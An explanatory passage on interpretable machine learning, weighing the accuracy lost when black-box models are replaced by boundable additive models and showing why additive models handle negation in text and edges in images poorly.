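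These figures do not show how much accuracy is lost by giving up a black box, because every model in the table is easy to bound. The loss depends on the task and on the model that replaces the black box. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, neural networks were much more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression is the least flexible kind of additive model, so the comparison probably overstates what a developer would lose by choosing an additive model that can fit curves. The only reliable way to measure the loss is to train both kinds of model on the data in question and compare them on new examples, including the rare groups for which errors do the most harm.

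For text and images, the restriction to additive models is much more serious. Suppose a model judges reviews by adding a score for the adjective and a score for the word "not". It should give positive totals to "good" and "not bad" and negative totals to "bad" and "not good", but no choice of scores can do this. Each pair of phrases contains "good", "bad" and "not" once, so both pairs have the same combined total, which cannot be both positive and negative.

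Images raise the same difficulty, because an edge depends on whether neighbouring pixels differ, not on how bright either one is. Terms for pairs of pixels would help, but even a 28 by 28 pixel image has 306,936 pairs, and a model with a term for each pair no longer has the easy guarantee.

A developer can instead use a neural network to turn an image into a few meaningful features, such as the size and shape of a tumour, and an additive model to make the final prediction from them. The exact guarantee then covers only the final step. If the network outputs the wrong size, the additive model will stay within its guarantee but base its prediction on that error. Wei and colleagues suggest that neural additive models, or networks based on continued fractions, may be accurate enough to replace a black box on some text and image tasks, but they propose this as future work.
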